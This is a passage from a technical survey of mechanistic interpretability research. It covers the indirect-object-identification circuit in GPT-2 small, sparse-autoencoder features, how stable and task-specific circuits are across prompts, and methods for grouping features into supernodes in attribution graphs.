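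Whether a head promotes one name or discards the other makes no difference if the name movers attend only to the two names, but it matters more as they attend more to other tokens. Suppose that a name mover gives "Mary" and "John" equal scores and attends to nothing else. Raising the score of "Mary" by 2 gives "Mary" 88% of the attention, and so does lowering the score of "John" by 2. If there is a third token with the same initial score, raising the score of "Mary" gives "Mary" 79%, but lowering the score of "John" gives "Mary" only 47%, because the third token takes much of the attention that "John" loses.

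### Three labels for each prompt

SAE features arrive without labels, and nobody knows in advance which features a perfect dictionary would contain. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2024), in *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control*, dealt with this by building a dictionary from labels and using it as a benchmark. They described every prompt by the three facts that matter in Wang and colleagues' algorithm: the name to output, the repeated name, and the order of the two. For each possible value of each fact, they averaged a node's activation over the prompts with that value and subtracted its average over all prompts. This gives one vector per value, and the activation on a prompt is approximately

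$$\hat{a} = \bar{a} + u_{\text{answer}} + u_{\text{repeated}} + u_{\text{order}}$$

where $\bar{a}$ is the overall average and the other three vectors belong to the values for that prompt. On the prompt with Mary and John, they are the vectors for "the answer is Mary", "the repeated name is John" and "the answer comes first".

The approximation discards everything else about the prompt, including the place and the object. When Makelov and colleagues replaced activations with it at the main stages of the circuit, the model still did the task well. This is close to a direct test of conditional irrelevance. On these prompts, once the three facts are fixed, the other details in the activations make little difference to the answer. The researchers also tried other sets of labels, and none worked better.

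They then edited the facts one at a time. To change the answer from "Mary" to "Anna" at some stage of the circuit, they subtracted the vector for Mary and added the vector for Anna. For comparison, they patched in the complete activation from a prompt whose answer really was Anna. For each of the three facts, the model made the same prediction after both interventions more than 80% of the time. The result is less informative for the repeated name, because on most of those prompts the model already made the same prediction with no edit as with the full patch.

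These vectors support the variables in the 2022 explanation, but they cannot show that these are the right variables for other text. In the standard prompts, "and" always joins the two names, so "the answer comes first" and "the repeated name follows 'and'" are true of exactly the same prompts and have the same average. Only prompts that separate the two, like those of Kissane and colleagues, can show which one the model uses.

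Makelov and colleagues next trained SAEs on the activations of individual heads, some on prompts from this task and others on web text. To edit a fact, they used an algorithm to choose a few features to remove and a few to add, bringing the activation as close as possible to its target.

With up to six changes, the task SAEs could switch the order of the names and, to a small extent, the answer. The web-text SAEs often needed 32 or more changes to have a noticeable effect, and they did no better than task SAEs with random feature directions that stayed fixed during training. The researchers did not tune their SAEs exhaustively and expect that better ones are possible.

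### A cause that the features miss

A circuit of learned features can omit something that matters, as with name mover head 10.0. The head's queries carry both the answer and the repeated name, and removing either changes the logit difference by about 0.5. Task SAEs learned a separate feature for almost every name as the answer, but at most 22 clear features for names in the repeated role, although the dataset has 216 names. Larger dictionaries, more data and longer training did not help.

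Makelov and colleagues call this feature occlusion. They suspected that the SAEs learn the larger signal at the expense of the smaller one, since the labelled dictionary's vectors for the answer are slightly longer than those for the repeated name. When they shrank the answer vectors in the activations, the SAEs found more features for the repeated name. Without the labels, a researcher reading this head's features would probably conclude that its queries hardly involve the repeated name.

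The task SAEs also tended to represent the order of the names with far more than two features, although the order has only two values. Many of these features have no clear meaning. Other features respond to arbitrary-looking groups of names, including one that responds to 23 names.

Even so, the features add detail about individual heads that Wang and colleagues did not report. Duplicate token head 3.0 encodes position as well as the repeated name, while the duplicate token heads in the first layer encode almost only the name. Head 7.3, one of the S-inhibition heads, was the only head in the circuit with many features for gender. In the name movers, the key features concern position, alone or combined with a name, while the value features mostly concern names. This suggests a name mover uses position to select which token to attend to, then copies whichever name is there.

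### What the heads do outside the task

Some of the new findings concern behaviour that these prompts do not test. The original account labelled head 10.7 a negative name mover because it lowers the logit of the right name. Kissane and colleagues found features in layer 10 that lower the logits of words that appeared earlier in the text, and head 10.7 contributed most to them. McDougall, Conmy and colleagues had already described the head's role as copy suppression in *Copy Suppression* (2023). On this account, 10.7 treats "Mary" as it would treat other words that the model is about to repeat. Copy suppression is a better label for the head, but it does not change the circuit for this task, in which the head still attends to "Mary" and lowers that name's logit.

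The same applies to the two induction heads in layer 5 that Kissane and colleagues compared. Head 5.1 mostly responds when at least two tokens in a row match an earlier passage, while head 5.5 needs only one. When the researchers broke the second match in real examples, the attention of 5.1 to the predicted token fell from 0.55 to 0.05, but that of 5.5 was still 0.43. In the prompt about Mary and John, the words before the two occurrences of "John" differ, so only one token matches. This may be why 5.5 is in the circuit and 5.1 is not, which the 2022 search found but did not explain.

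### Components of the weights

Cao and colleagues divided the model's weight matrices into components, each of which operates only on tokens where a learned feature of the activations is present. They then looked for the components that produce each class of head's attention pattern on the original prompt about Mary and John.

| Head | Components in the query | Components in the key | Attention after removing them |
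|---|---|---|---|
| 3.0, duplicate token | "John" | "John" | Second "John" attends much less to the first |
| 4.11, previous token | Follows a name | A name | "went" attends much less to "John" |
| 5.5, induction | A name | Follows a name | Induction pattern disappears |
| 8.6, S-inhibition | A preposition | A name or pronoun, more strongly if repeated | "to" attends much less to the second "John" |
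| 9.6, name mover | A preposition, or words around a name | A name | "to" attends less to "Mary" |

These edits change the weights, so they are good evidence that the components matter to each head's attention. The components also connect across heads, and those that write "duplicate name" in head 3.0 and an induction signal in head 5.5 are among the strongest inputs to head 8.6. The researchers confirmed the induction label independently by repeating a random sequence of tokens and checking that the component was more active on the second copy than on the first.

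The evidence is limited to attention patterns. For each edit, Cao and colleagues recomputed one head's attention from the same inputs but did not report how much the model's preference for "Mary" changed. Their scores for connections between layers also leave out normalisation.

In head 5.5, the components are still too coarse. At the second "John", the head has to find "went", the word after the first "John". But "and" also follows a name, "Mary", so a query for "a name" and a key for "follows a name" would seem to fit both words. Removing this pair of components eliminates the induction pattern, so the pair is necessary, but it does not explain why the head picks "went" over "and". The previous token head writes a more specific signal, for words that follow names such as John, James and Joan. Cao and colleagues found no component of 5.5 that reads this signal, and suggest that using more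 components might reveal one.

Similarly, Cao and colleagues found no component specific to "Mary" in the name mover, head 9.6. At "Mary", the most important component of the value matrix responds to women in general. It raises an output component that predicts a woman's name and lowers one that predicts a man's. Two of the most important outputs of head 8.6 also concern gender. The one that promotes female pronouns had the largest effect, but it contributes little to where 9.6 attends.

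A circuit that distinguishes only men from women gives the right answer for Mary and John, but it would fail on "When Mary and Anna went to the store, Anna gave a drink to". The model almost always preferred the right name on Wang and colleagues' prompts, many of which presumably paired two names of the same gender, so it must have some way to copy a particular name. Gender may be an extra cue that helps when the names differ in gender, or it may be the closest match to "Mary" that a limited set of components could provide.

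### A prompt on which discarding fails

The three steps give no answer if both names are repeated. GPT-2 small made more mistakes when Wang and colleagues repeated "Mary", which they took as support for their algorithm. However, a model that literally discarded every repeated name would have to guess and would be wrong about half the time, whereas GPT-2 small was wrong only 23.4% of the time.

The finer accounts suggest why. The features that Kissane and colleagues identified are active at the second "John" and encode the position of the first "John", and the extra "Mary" changes neither. So the S-inhibition heads could still receive the right signal from the second "John". The component that Cao and colleagues found in the key of head 8.6 responds to repeated names in general, so it would draw some of the head's attention to the second "Mary", which could explain the extra mistakes. This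 is a guess that combines results from different prompts, but it is easy to check by measuring how head 8.6 divides its attention between the two repeated names and whether the model fails when "Mary" gets more of it.

### What each kind of node adds

| Kind of node | New | Relabelled | Still unexplained |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAE features of whole attention layers (Kissane and colleagues) | The position signal depends on "and" | Induction and duplicate token heads | Outputs of the S-inhibition heads and name movers |
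| SAE and transcoder features on two prompts (Ge and colleagues) | Different features find "Mary" for each order of the names | Name movers, S-inhibition, induction and previous token heads | Whether the difference holds on other prompts |
| Averages for labelled facts (Makelov and colleagues) | Three facts are nearly enough to predict the answer | The variables in the 2022 algorithm | How the model computes the facts |
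| SAE features of single heads (Makelov and colleagues) | Position and gender in particular heads | Most head roles | The repeated name in the queries of 10.0 |
| Weight components (Cao and colleagues) | Which parts of a head's weights produce its attention | All the head classes examined | How 5.5 finds "went" and how 9.6 copies "Mary" |

A new detail improves the explanation only if it still makes a difference when the coarser account's variables are held constant. The dependence on "and" meets this condition. With the order of the names fixed, changing that one word removed between 32% and 71% of the effect of layers 5 and 6, so "first or second name" was too coarse a description of the signal. It is still unclear whether the signal depends on "and" specifically or on any joining word. Patching from prompts with "or" and "as well as" would help settle this, especially if the baseline were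 the layers' average output instead of zero.

For both orders of the names, the coarse description is that the name movers attend more to "Mary" than to "John". The model could do this by promoting "Mary" or by discarding "John", and the difference may not affect the answer. To test this, an experimenter could add 2 to Mary's attention score in one run, subtract 2 from John's in another, and compare the logit differences. If they are equal, promoting and discarding can count as one rule for this task. Otherwise, the next step is to ablate the features behind each rule and record the scores of both names.

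The averages for labelled facts give the clearest case of irrelevant detail, since the model can do the task from three facts per prompt. The features of single heads mostly divide those facts further. One could test whether the pieces of the order signal matter separately by swapping the active pieces for those from another prompt with the same order and checking whether the name movers' attention changes. If it does not, the pieces can form a single node. The repeated name in head 10.0 is relevant detail, because the labelled vectors show that it affects the answer, but the SAEs mostly miss it.

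The row for weight components is the most doubtful. If the only effect of interest is the answer "Mary", knowing which components make head 8.6 attend to "John" adds little to knowing that it does so. The finer description would matter if removing the components harmed this task but left the head's other functions intact. An experimenter could test this by deleting the pair from head 8.6, measuring the damage to the model's output on prompts with same-gender and different-gender names and on ordinary text, and comparing it with the damage from ablating the whole head.

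## Which circuits are specific to a task and stable across its prompts

The studies of indirect object identification (IOI) examined only that task, so they cannot show whether the same nodes would also appear in the circuit for another task, such as adding two numbers. Li and Subramani ran the most direct test of this. They found circuits for the same six tasks at several levels of granularity and measured both consistency, meaning whether the same nodes recur across prompts of one task, and specificity to the task.

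### How the test works

The tasks are two-digit addition, Boolean logic, IOI, multiple-choice questions about the colours of objects in a passage, and the easy and hard parts of ARC, a set of multiple-choice science exam questions. The five models come from the Gemma 2, Llama 3.2 and Qwen3 families and have 2.6 to 4 billion parameters. Li and Subramani used 1,000 prompts per task to find the circuits and 200 others to measure accuracy.

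For each prompt $i$, they scored every node with EAP-IG or relevance patching (RelP) and kept the top 10% as that prompt's circuit, $C_i$. The task's circuit $S$ contains every node that appears in at least half of the prompt circuits. Reuse is the average share of a prompt's circuit that belongs to the task's circuit:

$$\text{reuse} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \frac{|S \cap C_i|}{|C_i|}$$

Suppose three prompts have the circuits {a, b, c}, {a, b, d} and {a, e, f}. Only a and b appear in at least half of them. These two nodes make up 2/3, 2/3 and 1/3 of the respective circuits, so reuse is the average of those shares, or 56%.

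Necessity compares ablating $S$ with ablating a random set $R$ of other nodes, matched for size and for the mix of heads and MLP layers:

$$\text{necessity} = \frac{\text{accuracy without } R - \text{accuracy without } S}{\text{accuracy of the whole model}}$$

For specificity, let $\Delta_A^B$ be the number of percentage points of accuracy that task $A$ loses when the experimenter ablates the circuit of task $B$. The specificity gap for $A$ is

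$$\Delta_A^A - \frac{1}{5}\sum_{B \neq A} \Delta_A^B$$

If ablating the addition circuit lowers performance on addition by 60 points, and ablating each of the other five circuits lowers it by 58 on average, the 2-point gap means the addition circuit is barely specific to addition.

### What recurs and what discriminates

| Measure | Heads and MLP layers, EAP-IG | Heads and MLP layers, RelP | Neurons, EAP-IG | Neurons, RelP |
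|---|---|---|---|---|
| Median reuse | 88.6% | 78.4% | 3.9% | 4.5% |
| Average necessity | 0.56 | 0.11 | 0.49 | 0.50 |
| Average specificity gap | 0.7 points | 5.4 points | 29.4 points | 26.8 points |

In tests that set nodes to zero, component-level circuits were consistent across a task's prompts but not specific to the task, and neuron circuits showed the opposite pattern. Replacing activations with their averages gave the same contrast, with gaps of 1.6 and 6.9 points for components and 36.1 and 30.7 for neurons.

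Learned features were about as specific to a task as neurons, but far less stable across its prompts than components. In Gemma 2 2B, Li and Subramani repeated the EAP-IG experiment with SAE features of the residual stream. Average reuse was 17.3%, compared with 9.4% for neurons in the same model and at least 91% on every task for components. Most of the advantage over neurons came from addition, where reuse was 41% instead of 4%. The specificity gap, as a share of each task's normal accuracy, was 28.3% for features, 29.7% for neurons and −0.2% for components. Feature circuits were smaller than neuron circuits, averaging 226 nodes instead of 2,242. The experiment left the SAE errors in place during ablation, and in one layer these errors held 53% of the variance, so the results may understate how much the tasks depend on what the features represent.

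Addition is the only task with heads and MLP layers that are clearly specific to it. Ablating the components that appeared in every addition circuit but not in another task's removed 95% of the accuracy on addition and 25% on the other tasks. IOI is the exception among neuron circuits, since ablating its circuit left accuracy unchanged. Boolean logic also had low necessity at every level of granularity, but some of the models were barely better than chance at it, so ablating its circuits could not reduce their accuracy much.

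### Why different tasks share their coarse nodes

Under EAP-IG, the component-level circuits of two different tasks share 56% of their nodes on average, mostly because they contain many of the same MLP layers. Gemma 2 2B has 234 heads and MLP layers in total, so a prompt's circuit has about 24 nodes, and nearly all the nodes EAP-IG selects are among the model's 26 MLP layers. Any two sets of 24 layers chosen from 26 have at least 22 in common, whatever the tasks. In Llama-3.2-3B, the average addition circuit contains all 28 MLP layers.

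Ablating almost every MLP layer would ruin most tasks, so a specificity gap near zero is unsurprising. There is also no fair control for necessity in Gemma, because only two MLP layers lie outside the circuit and a random set cannot match the circuit's 24. RelP's average gap was small for a different reason, because it chose fewer MLP layers and its component-level circuits did little more damage than random nodes. Its gap was about 13 points in both Gemma models and close to zero in the other three.

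Li and Subramani looked more closely at the 17 components that belong to all six EAP-IG circuits in Llama-3.2-3B. Fourteen are MLP layers, which they did not analyse further. The other three are attention heads:

- L4H10 mostly attends to the token that marks the start of the text, a common way for a head to do almost nothing.
- L15H18 attends to whichever words the task depends on, such as the digits in addition or the names in IOI.
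- L9H21 divides its attention between the start of the text and the prompt, and favours the answer labels in multiple-choice questions.

L15H18 supports the idea that models have general machinery that each task reuses on different content. *Circuit Compositions* (2024) gives clearer evidence of reuse from a set of string-editing tasks. The circuit for copying a string is the smallest and lies largely inside the others. The circuit for repeating a string got 90% accuracy on copying, as one would expect if repeating includes copying, while the circuit for reversing a string got 0%. The overlap here follows from how the tasks are related, but overlap between addition and science questions is harder to explain that way.

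The neuron results suggest that whole MLP layers are at least partly too coarse. All the tasks share these layers, yet ablating one task's neurons within them harms that task far more than the others. The layers therefore contain parts that are separable by task, like the toy head that wrote $u$ for one task and $v$ for another. However, circuit size accounts for some of the difference. The neuron circuits in Gemma 2 2B cover about 1% of its neurons, whereas the component-level circuits cover about 10% of its components. When Li and Subramani raised the share of neurons they kept on each prompt from 10% to 30%, the specificity gap fell to 18.1 points for EAP-IG and 14.8 for RelP.

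Circuits of components may still be task-specific in their edges. Li and Subramani treated a circuit as a set of nodes and ignored the edges between them. Rai, Geva and Yao (2026), in *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, kept the top 5% of edges in Llama 3.1 8B and ablated the rest. Their circuit for addition had a faithfulness of 0.92 on addition but −0.17 on a task of naming the object in a given box. The circuit for the box task scored 0.60 on its own task and 0.12 on addition. Li and Subramani ablated the circuit instead of everything outside it, so edges may not fully explain the disagreement.

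### When low reuse does not mean too fine

Li and Subramani conclude that neurons are too fine-grained to describe a task in general. Low reuse alone does not establish this, partly because the measure penalizes fine-grained nodes. A circuit with 10% of the neurons in Gemma 2 2B has about 24,000 neurons per prompt, whereas Arora and colleagues needed only about 200 in Llama 3.1 8B for subject-verb agreement. If the same 1,000 neurons performed the task on every prompt, and the other 23,000 had tiny scores and changed between prompts, reuse would be only about 4%. The necessity scores are consistent with this on most tasks. The few neurons that recur are responsible for about half of the models' accuracy, beyond what random neurons account for.

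Different neurons may also play the same role on different prompts. Suppose one neuron responds to "keys", another to "dogs" and a third to "teachers", and all three write the same signal for a plural subject. No neuron appears on more than a third of the prompts, so reuse is zero, even though the step in the computation is the same each time. The result depends on the total signal, not on which neuron supplied it, so in this case the right node is the group rather than the single neuron.

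The SAE results on IOI look like a case of this. Ablating the 256 features that recurred across IOI prompts left accuracy at 100%, whereas ablating each prompt's own top features made the right name vastly less likely. Li and Subramani infer that the recurring features encode the sentence template and that the features that select the name differ from prompt to prompt. The evidence is not decisive, because each prompt's set had roughly 1,000 to 3,000 features, and removing that many could do more damage than removing 256, regardless of what they represent.

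Franco, Rohr and colleagues (2026), in *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*, traced a separate IOI circuit for every prompt. The nodes are whole components, and each edge carries a signal, the part of one component's output that causes a later head to attend where it does. The circuits from GPT-2 small fell into two clusters according to which name came first. Name mover head 9.9 appeared in both but received very different signals, as finer studies of the task would suggest. In a multilingual model, the same components handled IOI in English, Spanish, French and Portuguese, but some signals were specific to a language. A graph of heads alone would show the stable part of these circuits and hide the variation in signals.

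Even component-level circuits vary across prompts when compared by their edges. In *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026) found a circuit for each of 1,000 agreement prompts in GPT-2 small. The sentence templates formed two groups, and circuits from different groups shared almost no edges.

Such differences need not mean different computations. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) extracted 75 circuits from five Pythia models on a task where the model sees a random sequence, then the start of it again, and has to continue the repetition. They varied only how common the words were. The circuits had different edges, even between samples of equally common words. But edges found only in the circuit for one frequency range also improved performance on the others. In all but the smallest model, a core of edges shared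 by most of the ranges kept at least 99% of the circuits' performance.

The same tests detected a real difference in small transformers trained to follow two different rules. However, they covered only edges between components, so they leave open whether neurons or features that differ between prompts are equally interchangeable.

Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026) report a more extreme result in *All Circuits Lead to Rome*. They searched for a second IOI circuit in GPT-2 while penalising any edge that the first one used. Both circuits chose the right name on every prompt, yet they shared only 96 (4.1%) of their 2,351 combined edges. Chen and colleagues conclude that the model normally has several mechanisms for one task. This is open to doubt, because the model was right only 46% of the time without the first circuit's edges, although 1,193 of the second circuit's 1,289 edges were still in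 place. Either the 96 shared edges are essential, or the second circuit works only when the rest of the model is switched off. In the latter case, the search built a route that the intact model does not rely on.

Some prompts within a task seem to need different mechanisms. Rai and colleagues wrote variants of the same task, such as IOI with two or three people, and tested whether the circuit for one variant was faithful on another. Across 136 pairs of variants, circuits transferred both ways for 43 pairs, only one way for 86 and neither way for 7. Median edge overlap was 0.45 for the pairs that failed in both directions and 0.54 for those that succeeded in both, so overlap was a poor guide to transfer.

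A single faithful circuit can also hide differences between tasks. When Rai and colleagues mixed addition with the box task and searched for one circuit, its faithfulness scores were 0.92 on addition and 0.70 on the box task. Of its edges, 15% came only from the addition circuit and 55% only from the box circuit.

### How much depends on the attribution method

EAP-IG's and RelP's component-level circuits for the same task had an overlap of 0.23, which is lower than the overlap between different tasks under EAP-IG (0.56) or RelP (about 0.38). The method therefore affected which nodes were in the circuit more than the task did. The two methods partly measure different things, since RelP ignores a node's effect on where heads attend. Li and Subramani also computed RelP's gradients only on the corrupted prompt, while EAP-IG computes them at several points.

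Other studies also find that circuits depend on the search method and the sample of prompts. Bayat Makou and colleagues report that, on the copying task, ACDC's circuits kept 79–99% of the larger models' accuracy, while EAP-IG circuits of the same size kept 2–15%. Wu and colleagues found that EAP-IG circuits change when the prompts are resampled from the same source, and that weighting the gradients differently made the circuits more stable.

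Better approximations will not remove all the variation, because the importance of a component varies from prompt to prompt in GPT-2 small even with exact patching, according to *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (2025). The circuits are not arbitrary, however. *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) varied choices such as the ablation, the threshold and the granularity for one task in one model, and the circuits had an instability score of 0.27, compared with 0.42 for random circuits of the same size.

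The contrast between components and neurons appeared under both methods, so it is more certain than which nodes belong to any particular circuit. However, high reuse is weak evidence that the model has a mechanism for the task. In OLMo-2-1B, whose training checkpoints are public, reuse was highest during the first 32 billion of about 4,000 billion training tokens, when accuracy on most of the tasks was still near chance.

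### Experiments that would separate the readings

Exact patching could show how much of the coarse result comes from the approximations. Gemma 2 2B has only 234 components, so patching each one on 100 prompts for each of the six tasks would take about 140,000 short runs. If exact patching also ranked the MLP layers first on every task, the overlap would come from the model rather than from EAP-IG.

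The 14 MLP layers that all six tasks share in Llama-3.2-3B could do general work, or they could contain separate neurons for different tasks. An experimenter could test this by ablating the neurons in these layers that score highly on every task, then ablating sets of the same size that score highly on only one. If ablating the common set did most of the damage to every task, the layers would be doing general work. If ablating each of the other sets mainly harmed its own task, the layers would be combining separate functions. The experimenter should measure the probability of the right answer as well as accuracy, since two ablations that both reduce the model to guessing would look equally harmful by accuracy alone.

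Testing whether different neurons play the same role requires swapping their outputs between prompts. Suppose that different neurons respond to the subjects of "The keys to the cabinet" and "The dogs near the gate". In a given layer, the experimenter replaces the summed output of the second prompt's neurons with that of the first prompt's neurons. If both groups only signal a plural subject, the model should still predict "are". The summed output from "The key to the cabinet" should make it predict "is", and that of an equal number of random neurons should have little effect. If the model stops predicting "are" after the plural swap, this would suggest that the prompts use different mechanisms, in which case merging the neurons into one node would hide the difference.

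## Does grouping features into supernodes restore the right level of detail?

If different neurons or features do the same job on different prompts, the group may be a better node than any of its members. Researchers already group the features of attribution graphs for the more practical reason that the graphs are too large to read. Birardi and Paulo (2026), in *Automatically Interpreting Attribution Graphs via Probe Prompting*, discarded the least influential features from Gemma 2 2B's graph for "the capital of the state containing Dallas is" and still had 1,182 left. Reading such a graph by hand takes an experienced person about two hours.

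Merging features into a supernode can be harmless if later parts of the model respond only to the group's overall activity, because it then doesn't matter which members supply that activity (conditional irrelevance). But someone who expects the model to use Texas as an intermediate step between Dallas and Austin may group whatever features seem related to Texas, and then find a Texas step in the graph.

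### The Dallas graph

Lindsey and colleagues studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku names Austin as the capital of the state that contains Dallas. They read the texts that activate each feature and grouped the features by hand. In the resulting graph of groups, "Dallas" leads to "Texas", "capital" leads to "say a capital", and both routes end at "say Austin". The model seems to combine this two-step reasoning with a shortcut.

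"On the Biology of a Large Language Model" tests the groups by suppressing each one in the original model. Suppressing "Dallas" weakened "Texas" and "say Austin" but hardly affected "say a capital", and the model named other state capitals. When "say a capital" was suppressed, the model gave answers that were not capitals.

They then tried to change the intermediate step. The graph for the same prompt with "Oakland" in place of "Dallas" has a "California" group where the first graph has "Texas". When they suppressed the Texas features on the Dallas prompt and activated the California ones, the model answered "Sacramento". Some swaps with places that are not US states needed a stronger intervention, perhaps because those features fit less naturally into the rest of the circuit.

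The swap is good evidence that one step represents the state, because a simple two-step model predicts the exact new answer. Lindsey and colleagues also fixed the groups before intervening, so they could not adjust them to fit the results. But they call their simplified diagrams "subjectively determined". Their graphs also gave them satisfying insight on only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, so the published groups come from the favourable cases.

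### Grouping by causes and effects

*ADAG* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) groups nodes with a clustering algorithm instead of a human reader. Its nodes are neurons in Llama 3.1 8B, selected with relevance patching, although the method also accepts learned features. For each neuron and prompt, it computes two profiles. The input profile records how much of the neuron's activation comes from each token in the prompt. The output profile records how much the neuron adds to the logit of each of the five most likely next tokens.

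These profiles cover distant words, which the usual method of looking at the text around a strong activation can miss. After the first three layers, the eight preceding tokens no longer explain a typical neuron's activation well.

Let $a_{ij}^c$ be the cosine similarity between the input profiles of neurons $i$ and $j$ on prompt $c$, and $b_{ij}^c$ the similarity between their output profiles. The overall similarity is

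$$S_{ij} = \frac{1}{|C_{ij}|} \sum_{c \in C_{ij}} \frac{2\,[a_{ij}^c]_+\,[b_{ij}^c]_+}{[a_{ij}^c]_+ + [b_{ij}^c]_+}$$

where $[\cdot]_+$ replaces negative numbers with zero and $C_{ij}$ is the set of prompts whose circuits contain both neurons. Each term is a harmonic mean, which is high only if both similarities are high. For example, similarities of 0.9 and 0.1 give 0.18, whereas an ordinary average would give 0.5. If two neurons respond to the same words but push the answer in opposite directions, the term is zero.

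$S_{ij}$ is also zero when two neurons never appear in the same circuit, so the plural neurons for "keys" and "dogs" in the earlier example could be clustered together only through other neurons that resemble both. This makes the method poorly suited to merging neurons that replace one another from prompt to prompt.

The researchers choose the number of clusters by hand. With 64 clusters on the questions about state capitals, no two neurons in the same cluster had entirely opposite output effects, compared with 10.3% of pairs for k-means, a standard clustering method. The clusters were also much more even in size than those from k-means. However, their silhouette score was only 0.19, where about 0 means overlapping clusters and values near 1 mean well-separated ones, so many neurons could almost as easily belong to another cluster. The test for opposite effects is also lenient, since a pair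 passes if the two neurons agree on even one of the outputs.

On the Dallas question, Llama gives "Austin" a probability of 96.5%. Setting the cluster "capital city first token" to zero made the model answer "Texas" with a probability of 93.4%. Setting "Dallas Texas" to zero lowered "Austin" to 52.7% and raised "Oklahoma" to 22.1%. These results broadly reproduce the earlier hand-made analysis of Llama, but that analysis had separate groups for Dallas and Texas. The clustering may have merged them because neurons for both steps trace back to the token "Dallas" and forward to "Austin", so their profiles look alike unless the dataset includes other Texan cities. A method that compares only the two ends of a chain can lose the middle step, which was the main finding of the original graph.

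The same cluster can also have opposite effects on different prompts. Ablating "state name bias" lowered the probability of "Sacramento" to 74.2%, compared with 94.1% after ablating an unrelated cluster about Jacksonville. On the question whose answer is "Atlanta", the same ablation raised the probability of the right answer to 43.6%, compared with 33.6% after ablating the Jacksonville cluster.

A second experiment used variants of a prompt that sometimes leads Llama to give harmful medical advice. Arora and colleagues formed 20 clusters from the circuits for these variants, then steered one cluster at a time on the original prompt.

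| Label of the cluster | Neurons | Harmful answers with the cluster at zero | Harmful answers with the cluster doubled |
|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | – | 28% | 28% |
| Pills safety redirect | 13 | 88% | 20% |
| Ridiculous-to-introductory | 23 | 12% | 90% |
| Urgent medication reminders | 51 | 0% | 52% |
| Medication safety deflection | 23 | 0% | 38% |
| Unsafe pill advice framing | 38 | 56% | 38% |

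The clusters affect the model's answers, but two of the labels would mislead someone trying to make the model safer. Removing the cluster labeled "medication safety deflection" eliminated harmful answers, while removing the one labeled "unsafe pill advice framing" doubled them.

### Grouping by behaviour on test prompts

Birardi and Paulo label features by how they respond to new sentences. A language model lists the main concepts in the prompt and its answer, then writes a few short test sentences, such as "A major city in Texas, USA is Dallas". On the original prompt, one feature looked like a detector for the word "is". On the test sentences, it was also active on "the" and "as", consistently just before the word "capital". The method therefore labels it as a feature for saying "capital".

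Fixed rules assign each feature to one of four roles: responding to one word, responding to a family of related words, responding diffusely to a whole sentence, or making a particular next word more likely. Features with the same role and name form a supernode. The number of roles is a choice, since standard clustering methods found 8 to 13 natural groups in the same measurements. The assignments are fairly stable, however, because moving any one threshold by 10% changed the role of at most 1.5% of features.

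To test the groups, Birardi and Paulo generalised the Texas–California swap. They suppressed the features for one state and amplified those for another, leaving attention free to change, and checked whether the model now named the second state's capital. They compared the results with two controls:

- **Random features.** These match the groups in number and in how they are spread over the layers, but come from outside the groups.
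- **Influential features.** These are the highest-ranked features in the graph, as many as it takes to match the total influence of the groups.

| Task | Pairs | Labelled groups | Random features | Influential features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capital of the state containing a city | 2,450 | 72.8% | 0.7% | 4.2% |
| Author of the book with a character | 90 | 77.8% | 0.0% | 4.4% |
| Founder of the company behind a product | 132 | 41.7% | 7.6% | 1.1% |
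| First name of a painting's artist | 90 | 18.9% | 1.1% | 7.1% (56 pairs) |

The groups did much better than either control on the first three tasks. On paintings, the advantage over influential features was not statistically significant. The figures for the groups are also generous, because the experimenters tried seven combinations of groups for each pair, such as state and capital without city, and kept the one that worked best. Before they tuned the intervention strength, this gave 69.8% on state capitals, compared with 43.6% when they used the best single combination for all pairs.

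The experimenters could not choose among combinations of the influential features in the same way. In an earlier version of the experiment, with Dallas as the target and the other 49 states as sources, Birardi and Paulo labeled these features by group and let the procedure choose among the groups. The swap then worked for 82% of the states using the 200 most influential features, compared with 2% when all of them had to be amplified together. Much of the advantage of grouping therefore comes from showing experimenters which features to leave out. Amplifying the city features along with the rest usually made the swap less successful, because they represent the model's input rather than the answer it should give.

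The Dallas experiment also compared the automatic groups with hand-made ones. The automatic groups redirected the model to "Austin" from 40 of the 49 states and the hand-made groups from 38, but the automatic groups amplified an average of 96.5 features per swap, compared with 4 for the hand-made groups. Neither random features nor the hand-made groups with shuffled labels ever redirected the model to "Austin".

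Swaps can also show that a label is wrong. When Birardi and Paulo replaced Windows with the Oculus headset by amplifying the "company" group, the model wrote about the product instead of naming the founder. The features in that group apparently represented the product, although the researchers' template had a slot for the company.

Suppressing an answer is a much weaker test of a group's label than redirecting the answer. In the state-capital experiment, random features eliminated the original answer in 83.4% of trials, nearly as often as the labelled groups did (92.8%). So if removing a group lowers the probability of the right answer, that alone is weak evidence that the group's label is correct.

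### Grouping by a language model's judgement

Patel, Zhang and Hu (2026), in *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs*, gave the whole task to a language model, GPT-5 mini. It first writes a description of each feature from five texts that activate it and the tokens that the feature promotes or suppresses. It then groups the descriptions in three phases:

1. Read the 50 most influential features and propose groups, leaving out any features that seem irrelevant.
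2. Read the remaining features in batches of 50. Add each one to an existing group, leave it out or, in rare cases, start a new group.
3. Drop irrelevant groups, merge equivalent ones and move misplaced features.

Written rules guide these decisions. For instance, features that promote an output can be grouped only with each other, and the model should avoid groups for punctuation. The model divides features more or less finely depending on the prompt. On the Dallas prompt, it may merge features for neighbouring southern states but keep Texas separate.

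Patel and colleagues compared their automatic groups with the groups people had made in 15 graphs. In one test, a language model was given a description of a group and had to pick which of ten features belonged to it. It succeeded 66.6% of the time for human groups, 83.1% for automatic groups made from the 100 most influential features, and 93.4% for automatic groups made from every feature. In a second test, which used passages of text instead of features, the human and automatic groups scored about the same.

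The first test may favour larger groupings, because its nine wrong options are features that the annotator left ungrouped. An annotator who groups only 34 features probably leaves out many that would fit one of the groups, which makes the question harder, whereas the full automatic procedure leaves few relevant features ungrouped. Both tests measure whether a group's members resemble one another, which does not establish that they have the same effect on the model.

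The researchers also checked for the intermediate step on 100 questions like the Dallas one, half about US states and half about countries. The annotator found a group for the right state or country in 97 of them. Doubling the activity of these groups generally raised the probability of the right answer, even when the model had originally answered wrongly, and setting that activity to zero lowered it.

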